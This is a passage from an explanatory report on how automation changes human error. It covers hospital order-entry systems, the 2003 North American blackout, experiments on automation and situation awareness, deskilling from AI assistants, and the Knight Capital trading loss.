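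Prescribers recognize these new errors. For *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers*, Alshahrani, Marriott and Cox (2020) interviewed 23 doctors, nurses and pharmacists at an English hospital, and 18 of them mentioned picking the wrong item from a list. One junior doctor said that with handwriting "you know what you're writing". A senior doctor described a patient who took 10 mg of a muscle relaxant once a day and had trouble swallowing. When the team switched the order from tablets to liquid, the system reset the dose to 5 mg three times a day.

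Computerized order entry prevents omissions only if the software rejects incomplete orders. *Understanding the Nature of Medication Errors in an ICU* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2014) examined 534 orders for high-risk drugs in intensive care at a Korean hospital that had used order entry since 1996. More than half contained an error, and nearly all of these errors were omissions, usually of the route of administration. Nurses intercepted about 93% of them by following the unit's protocol, but they often recorded the drug as ordered rather than as given, which left errors in the patient's record even when the treatment was correct.

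### Error rates on paper and on screen

In *Medication errors*, Shulman, Singer and colleagues (2005) followed a London intensive care unit as it switched from paper prescribing to a computer system with no automatic warnings. The unit's pharmacist found errors in 6.7% of 1,036 handwritten prescriptions and 4.8% of 2,429 computerized ones, and the rate kept falling over the 37 weeks after the switch. But the only three errors that could have killed or permanently harmed a patient were in computerized prescriptions. In one, a doctor using the menus ordered diamorphine, a strong opioid, at 7 mg per kilogram of body weight instead of 7 mg in total, which was about 70 times the intended dose. A pharmacist or nurse caught each of the three errors before the patient received the drug.

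Those three errors are only limited evidence that computerized prescribing was riskier. The computer sample was more than twice as large as the paper one, so if both methods carried the same risk per prescription, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of all three errors falling in the computer sample. One of them probably came from not knowing the difference between two forms of a drug, which can happen on paper too. The diamorphine order is better evidence of a new danger, because the way it went wrong depended on the menu.

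Errors fell much more in a trial at Ghent University Hospital in Belgium. Colpaert, Claus and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of computerized physician order entry on medication prescription errors*, compared one computerized intensive care unit with two neighboring units that still used paper. A nurse assigned patients to the units at random and the same doctors rotated through all of them, which makes the comparison fairer than most. They found errors in 27.0% of paper prescriptions and 3.4% of computerized ones. Three quarters of the difference was in minor errors such as illegible writing and abbreviations, but errors that harmed patients also fell, from 12 to 2. Double prescriptions, which were rare on paper, became one of the most common errors on the computerized unit, though staff caught them or they did no harm.

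The London and Ghent results differ partly because Shulman and colleagues did not count abbreviations as errors. The design of the systems probably mattered too. The Ghent system had detailed ready-made orders for each drug, with separate doses for patients with failing kidneys, so doctors rarely had to build an order from menus. According to Colpaert and colleagues, two of the three most serious London errors could not have happened on the Ghent system.

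The largest of these early comparisons was *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates* (Westbrook, Reckmann and colleagues, 2012). Independent pharmacists reviewed the charts of 3,291 admissions at two Sydney hospitals, before and after three wards began using one of two commercial systems. Total errors fell by 57.5% to 66.1% in those wards. In three comparison wards that stayed on paper, they fell by 11% to 20%, which could have been due to chance.

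Nearly all of this fall came from unclear, incomplete or improperly authorized orders, which almost disappeared. Clinical errors, such as the wrong drug or dose, rose from 1.02 to 1.39 per admission, though the rise was statistically significant in only one of the three wards. Westbrook and colleagues called an error system-related if the software's design probably contributed to it and another cause, such as not knowing the drug, was unlikely. Without these errors, clinical errors would have dropped to 0.83 per admission.

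Serious errors still fell by 44%, and about two thirds of that fall came from the unclear and incomplete orders. Some of those orders could have done real harm, so getting rid of bad handwriting reduced the risk to patients.

A year later Westbrook and colleagues published a closer analysis of the errors in the computerized wards. Per 100 admissions, it comes to this:

| Prescribing errors per 100 admissions | Paper | Computer |
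|---|---|---|
| Errors not caused by the system | 406 | 107 |
| System-related errors | 0 | 78 |
| Total | 406 | 185 |

The systems prevented 299 errors and added 78, so new errors offset about a quarter of the gain. Only 11 of the 493 system-related errors were serious. But the pharmacists' audit could not detect a wrong menu choice if the resulting drug was plausible for the patient, so the true number of new errors was higher. According to the records, staff had detected only 13% of the system-related errors before the audit, including 3 of the 11 serious ones.

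The two Sydney systems encouraged different mistakes. One led doctors to build most orders themselves from menus, and selection errors were about four times as common there. The other relied on prewritten orders, and its users more often forgot tasks that paper had never required, such as changing a default start time. Yet the system-related share of errors was 42% at both hospitals. Eight errors at the second hospital came from mistakes in the prewritten orders, which the hospital's own review had missed. These were set-up errors, like the outdated rates table. Prewritten orders worked well in Ghent, but a mistake in one can reach many patients.

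Most of this research measures only prescribing errors. In *An Observational Study of the Impact of a Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Hernandez, Majoul and colleagues (2015) also observed nurses filling patients' pill boxes and giving the drugs on an orthopedic ward in Paris. Prescribing errors fell from 30.1% to 2.4%, but a pharmacist began checking every order when the software was introduced, so the software can't be credited with the whole drop. Nurses' errors in filling the pill boxes hardly changed (35.3% before and 31.9% after), and errors in giving the drugs fell only from 17.1% to 14.2%. Doses given at the wrong time became more common. The observations covered only two days before the change and two after, so the small differences are weak evidence, but prescribing errors clearly fell far more than nurses' errors did.

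### Why the screen misled people

Error counts give little information about how errors happen. The best-known source on this is *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* by Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005), who studied a 750-bed American teaching hospital. They interviewed staff, ran focus groups, followed doctors and nurses at work, and surveyed 261 junior doctors. They identified 22 ways the prescribing system made medication errors more likely.

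Many of these mistakes happened when someone reasonably drew the wrong conclusion from the screen. The system listed doses in the sizes the pharmacy stocked. If patients usually needed 20 or 30 mg but the pharmacy bought 10 mg tablets, the screen showed 10 mg, and some doctors mistook this for the normal dose. In the survey, 73% of respondents said they had used the display in the past three months to find a low dose for a drug they did not often prescribe.

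Other errors arose from how the system fit with the rest of the hospital's work. Antibiotic approvals ran out after three days, and the reminder was a sticker on the paper chart, which doctors no longer looked at when ordering. If an intern entered an order after midnight for "tomorrow" at 7 a.m., it could arrive a day late. Seeing all of one patient's drugs could take 20 screens, and changing a dose did not cancel the old one, so a patient might get both. Allergy warnings appeared only after the doctor had placed the order, and doctors said this encouraged them to leave allergy checks to the pharmacist.

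Supporters of order entry quickly objected that the system dated from the late 1960s and that the study covered only one hospital, which had since stopped using it (American Medical News, 2005). Koppel and colleagues had already acknowledged in the paper that they studied only one hospital, but they added that the product had held as much as 60% of the market and that they had no reason to think it worse than others.

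A more basic limit is that the study didn't compare order entry with paper. Its survey measured how often doctors reported running into risky situations, not how many patients got the wrong drug, and it covered only 10 of the 22 risks. Pharmacists at the hospital also reviewed every order and rejected about 4%. So the study can't show whether order entry raised or lowered the number of errors. It does show where to look for new ones, and the later audits found several of the same kinds, including duplicate orders and orders that staff had failed to cancel properly.

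### An overdose that passed every check

In July 2013 a 16-year-old patient at the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco, swallowed 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one. The physician Robert Wachter, who works at the same university, reconstructed the case in *The Digital Doctor* (2015). The patient had been taking one tablet twice a day for a long time, and each tablet contained 160 mg of the ingredient that doctors use to set the dose. The order then went through these steps:

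1. Hospital rules required dosing by weight for anyone under 40 kg, and the patient weighed 38.6 kg. The doctor ordered 5 mg per kilogram, which the software converted to 193 mg.
2. The pharmacist saw that the nearest tablet was 160 mg. The difference was more than 5%, so the rules did not allow the pharmacist simply to round the dose, and the doctor had to enter it again.
3. The doctor typed 160, but the unit was still milligrams per kilogram. The software multiplied by the patient's weight and arrived at more than 6,000 mg. An overdose alert appeared, and the doctor clicked past it.
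4. The pharmacist, who was expecting the corrected order, also dismissed an alert and approved it.
5. A robot in the pharmacy packaged the tablets.
6. The nurse, who usually worked in a different unit, thought the number was strange. But the bar-code scanner confirmed that the tablets matched the order, and the nurse gave them.

The patient had a seizure but survived without lasting harm.

The slip in step 3 is the same mistake as the diamorphine error in London, which Shulman and colleagues had published eight years earlier and which a person caught. In San Francisco, each later check relied on the doctor's incorrect order. The robot and the scanner could confirm only that the tablets matched the order, and the scanner's confirmation made the nurse's correct suspicion look mistaken. Perrow's objection to safeguards that share information with the thing they guard applies here. Two rules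 meant to make dosing safer also helped cause the accident, since without them the doctor could have ordered one tablet.

The case also fits normal accident theory less well because nothing about it was tightly coupled. The dose was not urgent, and a phone call at any point would have stopped the error. High-reliability researchers would ask why a nurse who doubted the dose did not feel able to stop and call someone, which seems the more useful question here.

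Prescribers routinely dismissed alerts. Nanji and colleagues (2018), in *Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alert Overrides in Inpatients*, examined three years of alerts at an American teaching hospital and found that prescribers had overridden 73% of those about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. The researchers judged about 60% of the overrides appropriate, so roughly 44 of every 100 such alerts were overridden appropriately and 29 inappropriately. A doctor who learns from experience that most dismissed alerts did not matter is right, but is then more likely to miss the next dangerous order. In the English interviews, a junior doctor said, "you just keep clicking the warning off".

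An alert may also reach the wrong person. At one of the Sydney hospitals, senior doctors on ward rounds decided on the drugs and told junior doctors to enter them. The senior doctors never saw the alerts, and the junior ones ignored most of them.

### Deaths after installation

The most alarming result came from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. In *Unexpected increased mortality after implementation*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) tested whether order entry had reduced deaths among children transferred there for specialized care. The death rate instead rose from 2.8% to 6.57%, according to Digital Health's *Increased mortality after drug entry system installed* (2005). Carr and First (2014) summarized the study in *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality* and put the increase in risk at more than threefold.

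The suspected causes were mainly delays in care rather than wrong prescriptions. The hospital had installed the system in six days. Doctors took longer to enter orders, which kept them from the patient, and drugs arrived later because the hospital had moved them from the bedside to a central pharmacy. For a critically ill child, the right drug given late can be as dangerous as the wrong one, but an audit of prescriptions would count the order as correct. The steps in emergency care also depend on each other much more closely than those on an ordinary ward, where a ten-minute delay rarely matters. A before-and-after study of one hospital can't rule out other changes over the same period, such as differences in how ill the children were that the adjustment missed.

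Other children's hospitals did not see the same rise. According to *Computerized provider order entry implementation*, a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, one pediatric intensive care unit found no change in deaths over the 13 months after it installed its system. Its staff had prepared standard sets of orders to make entry faster. They also kept a way to get drugs outside the system in an emergency and insisted that doctors and nurses keep talking face to face. Each measure addressed a problem seen in Pittsburgh.

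At Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford, Longhurst and colleagues (2010) found that adjusted mortality fell by 20% after the hospital introduced order entry in 2007, though the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.8% to 40%. The hospital's own announcement, *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (2010), says other efforts to improve care may have contributed. Stanford also switched the whole hospital at once, according to Today's Hospitalist's *Finally some good news about CPOE*, so a sudden change can't by itself explain the deaths in Pittsburgh. The two hospitals more likely differed in how well they prepared. Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* reports that Stanford drew heavily on the experience of earlier hospitals, and that Pittsburgh later found the causes of its rise in deaths and reversed it.

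### Four years in a children's hospital

The best evidence on timing comes from an Australian children's hospital that introduced electronic order entry in 2016. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, divided the wards into eight groups that switched from paper in random order, which separates the system's effect from other changes in the hospital over those months. In the first 70 days, the overall rate of clinical errors did not change significantly, but the rate of potentially harmful errors rose by 62% after adjustment. A year later, the overall rate was 36% lower than on paper, but the rate of potentially harmful errors had only returned to about its level on paper.

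It would be natural to expect the new errors to fade as staff got used to the screens. Raban, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors*, went back to the same hospital to find out. They classified the potentially harmful errors by whether the technology had contributed to them. The following rates combine their counts with the paper rate from the earlier trial, without adjusting for differences between patients:

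| Potentially harmful errors per 100 orders | Paper | First 70 days | One year | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology-related | 0 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Other | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 3.7 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.6 |

Technology-related errors fell in the first year, evidently because practice helped users with unfamiliar screens, but after four years their rate was no longer significantly different from the start. Practice doesn't change the system's design, and when pharmacists re-entered the faulty orders in a test copy five years after installation, the system had a feature that could have helped prevent the error in only about a third of cases.

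The shift was clearest among the most serious errors. Reviewers rated 14 errors from the first 70 days of computerized order entry as potentially fatal, and the technology had contributed to 13 of them. The rate of potentially fatal errors was about the same as before, at 8 per 10,000 orders compared with 6 on paper. These rates are rough because there were so few cases, but they suggest that order entry at first replaced one set of potentially fatal mistakes with another of about the same size.

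By the fourth year, the hospital had about 30% fewer potentially harmful errors per order than when it prescribed on paper. Those unrelated to the technology had fallen by about 60%, but technology-related errors offset half of that reduction. In the Sydney adult wards, they offset a quarter of the reduction in all prescribing errors. The four-year comparison has no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from other changes at the hospital. But if the figures are roughly right, order entry reduced errors overall, and the errors it introduced are now the largest single target for further reductions.

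## Can people still step in when the automation fails?

The pharmacists and nurses who stopped bad computerized orders had the order in front of them and usually had time to query it. Control room operators have a harder task. They rely on software to monitor the plant or power grid, and if the monitoring fails, they first have to notice the failure. Bainbridge expected people to be bad at this, and a very large blackout and several decades of experiments now give some idea of how bad they are at it.

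When someone takes over badly from an automated system, they may have lost track of what it was doing, or their skills may have faded since it took over the work. A newcomer may never have learned those skills. These problems can look the same from outside, but they need different remedies. A better display can restore lost awareness in seconds, while faded skills need practice and missing ones need training from the beginning.

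### The blackout of August 2003

On August 14, 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio spread across the U.S. Midwest and Northeast and into Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force estimated that it affected about 50 million people. The task force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*, reconstructs the afternoon minute by minute.

The trouble started at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. Its operators could not follow every reading from lines and power stations at once, so they depended on an energy management system, software that collects the readings and sounds an alarm when something important changes. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm program stalled while processing an alarm. New readings piled up behind it and overflowed its buffers. No more alarms appeared, and the system had no way to warn anyone that they had stopped.

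| Time | What happened | What the operators knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm program stalls | Nothing appears to be wrong |
| 14:32 | A neighboring utility calls about a line that briefly disconnected at 14:27 | They have no alarm for it, and dismiss the call |
| 14:41–14:54 | The main server fails, then the backup | The computer staff get automatic pages but don't tell them |
| 15:05 | A first major line touches a tree and fails | They get no alarm |
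| 15:08 | The computer staff restart the main server | Nobody asks them whether the alarms work, and the alarms are still frozen |
| 15:32 | A second line fails | The regional coordinator calls four minutes later about an overload |
| 15:41 | A third line fails | A minute later, an operator tells the computer staff about the alarms |

All three lines failed because they touched trees that had grown too tall. They were carrying only 44%, 88% and 93% of their rated load. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines, and soon after 4 p.m. the failures spread beyond FirstEnergy's control.

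For most of this time, the rest of the energy management system was still collecting correct readings. Operators who knew the alarms had stopped could have searched the screens by hand, though this would have been slow. With both servers down, a screen that normally refreshed within three seconds could take up to 59 seconds. Some of the control room's paper charts kept drawing the last valid reading as a flat line, and the investigators found no sign that anyone noticed.

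The stall itself was a software fault, caused by a bug in four million lines of code, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004). People caused most of the other problems. FirstEnergy's alarm program had failed before, and the company had already decided to replace the system. When the computer staff restarted the server, its diagnostics showed every process running, so they assumed the problem was over. The company did not routinely calculate whether its network could survive the loss of another line. It had also let the trees grow, although its five-year cycle for clearing them was normal for the industry. In Reason's terms, these were mostly latent failures, and some were years old.

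The operators' own error was to trust the absence of alarms over the people who called. When the neighboring utility reported the disconnected line, an operator found nothing about it on FirstEnergy's system and decided the report was wrong or irrelevant. Similar calls came from a nuclear plant and from FirstEnergy's own eastern control center. The nurse in San Francisco deferred to a bar-code scanner in much the same way. In both cases, a person dismissed a correct warning because a machine seemed to contradict it.

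A backup can fail from the same fault as the system it protects. When the main server failed, the alarm program moved to the backup server still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Perrow saw this weakness in redundant parts that share something with what they protect.

Working alarms might not have prevented the blackout. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that investigators concluded FirstEnergy could have prevented it by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland. But that is a drastic step, and operators who hadn't studied what the next failure would do might not have taken it in time. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the body that oversaw the grid's reliability, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blames the decisions of people and organizations. That is a fair judgment of responsibility, but an engineer would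 still want to know that the program could stop without anyone finding out, because that flaw can be fixed.

For over an hour, the operators made no attempt to rescue the grid because they didn't know it needed rescuing, not because they had lost the skill to do it.

### The lumberjack effect

We can't tell from one accident whether automation generally makes people worse at taking over. Researchers have tested this by varying the degree of automation, which is how much of a task the machine performs, from gathering information to acting. In a hospital, a machine with little automation might only draw attention to abnormal symptoms. A more automated one would also suggest a diagnosis, the next would recommend a treatment, and the most automated would give the drug through a pump.

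The lumberjack effect is the idea that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020) that the name comes from the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. Their group had tested the idea in 2014 by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

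Few of those experiments reported how large their effects were, so the researchers ranked the degrees of automation and the results within each experiment, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A value of 1 means the rankings match exactly, and −1 means they are reversed.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
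| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness, an operator's knowledge of what the system is doing now and will do next, got worse with more automation in five experiments, didn't change in four and improved in two, so the experiments disagree more than the average suggests. The correlations measure only how consistently the results point in one direction, so a value of −0.34 doesn't mean that performance fell by a third. Nobody can use these figures to work out whether the gains in normal running outweigh the losses after a breakdown.

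The trade-off looked much steeper where the machine went from analyzing a situation to choosing what to do about it. In experiments that included this shift, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The proposed explanation is that people have to keep track of the situation when they choose their own actions, but not when they only approve a choice. This is plausible and would matter for any assistant that drafts a decision for someone to sign. But the researchers noticed the pattern only after looking at the results, and at most three of the six experiments in this group measured performance after a breakdown.

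The FirstEnergy case fits the general idea better than it fits this refinement. An alarm program only alerts operators, which puts it near the bottom of the scale, and FirstEnergy's operators still chose every action. They lost awareness anyway because the program stopped without any visible sign. How easily people can notice that a machine has failed may matter as much as how much of the work it does.

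### A test with licensed crews

The participants were students in all but four of the 18 experiments, so it is unclear how trained professionals would do. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reported an experiment with licensed operating crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant. The crews carried out procedures using a computer system with four degrees of automation, the lowest of which was fully manual. During a routine test of the pressure relief system, one valve stuck open, as at Three Mile Island, and the crew had to close another valve to stop the leak. Later disturbances made the stuck valve matter again.

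The crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. Their workload and their handling of the failure did not change measurably.

Other experiments had similar results. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a 2018 slide deck by Jamieson and Skraaning, picked out four experiments from the earlier analysis that had used pilots, air traffic controllers or military personnel. Three had measured situation awareness and only one had measured performance after a failure. None found that more automation made either worse. But the experiments were small (one had six participants and another had three per condition), so they could easily have missed a real effect.

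The slides also describe an earlier experiment in a French simulator, where automated procedures made routine work more efficient and didn't detectably harm awareness or performance after a failure. Its participants were mostly engineers who worked alone and didn't have to use the automated procedures. A summary table in the slides lists them as licensed operators, which makes the evidence from professionals look stronger than it was.

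Wickens and colleagues replied that the nuclear experiment was not a proper test. Their most serious objection was that a valve in the plant had failed, while the computer system that helped the crew kept working. The lumberjack effect is about what happens when that help disappears or gives bad advice, and good help may well make people better at dealing with a stuck valve. The experimenters answered that the automated procedure couldn't get past the stuck valve, so the crews did have to take over from it. That seems right, but a procedure that stops at an unmet condition gives the crew a clue, and FirstEnergy's operators had no equivalent.

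A second objection was that the experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't compare normal running with failure. This doesn't seem decisive, because both sides accept that automation usually helps in normal running, and the argument is about what happens when it fails.

The objection to the awareness measure is stronger. After each scenario, operators rated how important various readings had been, and the experimenters compared these ratings with experts' ratings. As Wickens and colleagues pointed out, an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. FirstEnergy's operators, for example, certainly knew that major lines mattered. Jamieson and Skraaning defended the measure by noting that it had detected differences between scenarios in other experiments. That shows it measures something, but perhaps not what an operator needs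 to know at the time.

There were also only eight crews in each condition, so the test could have missed a real drop in performance. The experimenters later added data from two more scenarios, which made the test considerably more sensitive, and still found no effect on response time or performance. The added data answer much of the objection about sample size, but not the one about what had failed.

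The crews' own ratings fitted the lumberjack effect. With more automation, they reported more trouble staying involved in the procedure, and the difference was statistically significant. Wickens and colleagues thought these ratings deserved more weight because they were the most direct evidence on the question. The experimenters thought the crews might just have disliked an unfamiliar system. Either could be true, and repeating the study with crews who had used the system for a year would help settle it.

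Jamieson and Skraaning also gave a general reason to distrust laboratory results. They share Perrow's view that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so behavior in one may not predict behavior in the other. But this argument also limits what their own evidence can support. If complex settings are that hard to predict, a reassuring result from one nuclear simulator doesn't carry over to a power grid, let alone to an office with an AI agent. Their experiment does show that the trade-off doesn't hold for every trained crew, but it doesn't show what such a crew would do if its computer system stopped working or gave it misleading information.

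### What counts as a failure of automation

Part of the disagreement was about what counts as an automation failure, which the same two researchers took up in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). Under a narrow definition, automation fails only when it breaks, such as when a program crashes. Under a very broad one, any unwelcome surprise counts, so almost every accident becomes evidence that automation failures are dangerous. They used three aviation incidents to show what the narrow definition leaves out, and proposed a classification of the ways automation can go wrong. It includes automation that works as designed in a situation its designers never planned for, and automation that changes to a mode its operators can't see.

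*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), one of the replies, argues that human factors specialists should mainly work out how displays can show what the automation is doing, whether it has broken down or is working as designed. On FirstEnergy's charts, for example, a flat line from a dead server looked the same as one from a quiet grid.

If the pensions office's assistant goes offline, it fails in the narrow sense, and every clerk notices within a minute. An agent that stops picking up one type of address change could fail unnoticed for weeks while its queue still looks short. Experiments that switch the automation off measure how well people cope once they know about the failure, but provide little evidence of how long people would take to notice it.

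### Emergency procedures on paper and on screen

Nuclear plants give their operators written procedures for emergencies, and newer control rooms put these on a computer. The simplest systems show the same pages on a screen. More advanced ones find the relevant readings, identify the next step, or carry out a series of steps after the operator approves them.

*Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested 20 students of nuclear engineering and related subjects on a simulated leak in a steam generator. Each student used paper procedures, the same pages on a screen, and a computer-based version that displayed the readings for each step. To measure situation awareness, the experimenters froze the simulation at a random moment and asked the students about the state of the plant. With the computer-based version, students performed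 best and had the lowest workload, but they also had the lowest situation awareness.

The students' answers suggest why. They understood the plant equally well with all three versions, but with the computer-based one they noticed less and were worse at predicting what would happen next. Qing and colleagues think this was because one screen showed everything needed for the current step, so the students looked less at the other three screens. With the paper version, they had to search for each reading and saw other information along the way. An AI assistant that summarizes a file for an office worker removes the same kind of searching.

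The licensed crews, by contrast, became more aware with more automation. The students had three hours of training, worked alone, and were questioned during the emergency instead of afterwards, and any of these differences could explain the conflicting results. Because the procedures never failed, the experiment supports only the half of the lumberjack effect that concerns loss of awareness.

Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, tested how people handled faults in a simulated chemical plant simple enough to run without operating experience. They compared manual control, full automation and two arrangements in between. More automation improved performance in normal conditions but worsened awareness and performance when there was a fault. The researchers had hoped to avoid this trade-off with "adaptable" automation, which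 lets the operator decide which tasks to hand over. In normal conditions, it came closer to the performance of full automation than the other intermediate arrangement did, but it was no better for awareness or for dealing with faults.

More automation doesn't always reduce workload. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*, compared two ways for students to supervise an automated emergency procedure. In one, the system acted only when the student told it to. In the other, it went ahead by itself unless something unusual came up or the student intervened. The students' overall workload was about the same, but they felt more time pressure when the system went ahead by itself, with an average rating of 28 against 19. An office that lets an agent act unless a clerk objects may save the clerk some clicks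 but also limit the time they have for each decision.

### Losing a skill

So far, the people who did badly mostly lacked information. Skill loss is harder to study because it happens slowly and researchers need to know how good someone was before.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation progressively switched off. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even though many rarely practiced it. They had much more trouble with the thinking manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognizing a failed instrument. Bainbridge's warning about fading skill may therefore apply more to judgment than to manual control, which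 is a concern for office work because nearly all of it is judgment.

The best-known study of skill loss with modern AI concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the live video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four Polish centers that introduced such a system in late 2021 and from then on used it or not depending on the date of the examination. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

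Before their clinics introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. All 19 doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

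There are good reasons to doubt that this was a loss of skill. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI, so other changes over those months, such as a different mix of patients or a heavier workload, could have caused the drop. Doctors also found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without any help a few months earlier. AI of this type usually raises detection rates, so something else may have been lowering them.

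The drop was also oddly fast. The doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, and it's hard to believe that someone who has done 2,000 colonoscopies would forget how to spot an adenoma after three months of part-time help. They may instead have got used to waiting for the machine's marker and searched less actively without it, more like the students who stopped looking at the other screens. A missed adenoma harms the patient just as much either way, but a lapse of attention might wear off within days. A study that followed the doctors through several weeks without AI could show whether they had lost skill or become less attentive.

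### Never learning it

Experienced doctors and pilots had the skill to begin with, but a beginner who starts with an AI assistant may never acquire it. Trials with people learning to program have tested this directly.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a code library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken right afterwards without AI, this half averaged 50%, while those who had worked by hand averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI users finished only slightly faster, and the difference could have been chance. Those who asked the assistant to explain things did better on the quiz than those who let it write everything. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious programmers may just have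 learned more.

An earlier trial found no such harm. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners in Introductory Programming*, Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023) taught Python to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 and let half of them use an AI code generator. The AI group completed more of the exercises. A week later, working without it, they did slightly better than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, every learner had to modify the code by hand after each exercise. This probably forced the AI group to understand what the AI had written, while the professional programmers could skip that step.

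Both trials were short, and a quiz about one library is limited evidence of how people's skills develop over a career. Together, the results suggest that people learn less when the assistant lets them skip the part of the work that teaches them something.

In the pensions office, outages alone would be a weak reason to worry about clerks losing practice. Suppose the office sends 3,000 letters a year and the assistant is down for two working days, so the clerks write about 24 letters by hand. If lack of practice has doubled their error rate from 8% to 16%, that adds about two wrong letters a year. A power grid is different because a few hours without automation can do more damage than years of normal running.

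The greater harm to the office could come on ordinary days. Clerks need the same knowledge to check the assistant's draft letters as they once needed to write the letters themselves. A clerk who has forgotten how to work out a widow's pension, or who joined last year and never learned, is unlikely to notice that the assistant got it wrong.

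## Did automated trading and payment checks remove mistakes from finance?

In large financial markets, computer programs now decide when to buy and sell, and send the orders. People used to do this work on trading floors, where a trader could mishear a price or write down the wrong quantity. Those slips disappear when no person handles the order. But people still write the programs, install them and set limits on what they may do. A trader's slip usually spoiled one order, while a badly installed program can spoil every order it sends until somebody stops it.

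### Knight Capital and the eighth server

On August 1, 2012, the brokerage firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Knight accounted for around a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated. Its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to changes, begun nine years earlier, to a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges.

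1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function of this program called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg to stop once it had filled a customer's order. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked afterwards.
3. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg.
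4. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Knight had no rule that a second person must check, and nobody did.
5. On August 1, orders arrived with the switch on. Seven servers ran the new code, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer knew when to stop.

The eighth server received 212 customer orders and turned them into more than 4 million trades, or about 19,000 for each order.

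From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 warning emails that named the program and the error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alarms or told staff to treat them that way, and staff generally didn't read them. FirstEnergy's operators, by contrast, had missed their problem because their alarms stopped.

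When the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account that held unmatched trades. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. The monitoring screen didn't display limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff then tried to find the fault while the program kept trading. They reasonably suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, but this made the problem worse because those servers started running Power Peg too.

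Normal accident theory fits much of this story. Each change was harmless until it combined with the others, and the attempted repair added to the damage. The SEC's view is closer to that of the high-reliability school, since the agency concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the loss. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to quote live prices, and had fixed only that problem.

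This combination of faults would have been hard to predict, but Knight didn't need to predict it. The SEC pointed out that the firm had no control comparing the orders leaving the program with those entering it. Such a control could have stopped the trading whatever the cause. This is a good argument against the more pessimistic reading of Perrow, at least for accidents that all produce the same visible symptom.

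Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first case under a rule on brokers' access to markets. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings, so no court ruled on them.

### The Flash Crash

Knight's loss began inside one firm. It is much harder to say who made a mistake in the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when US markets lost about $1 trillion in value in less than half an hour and then rebounded.

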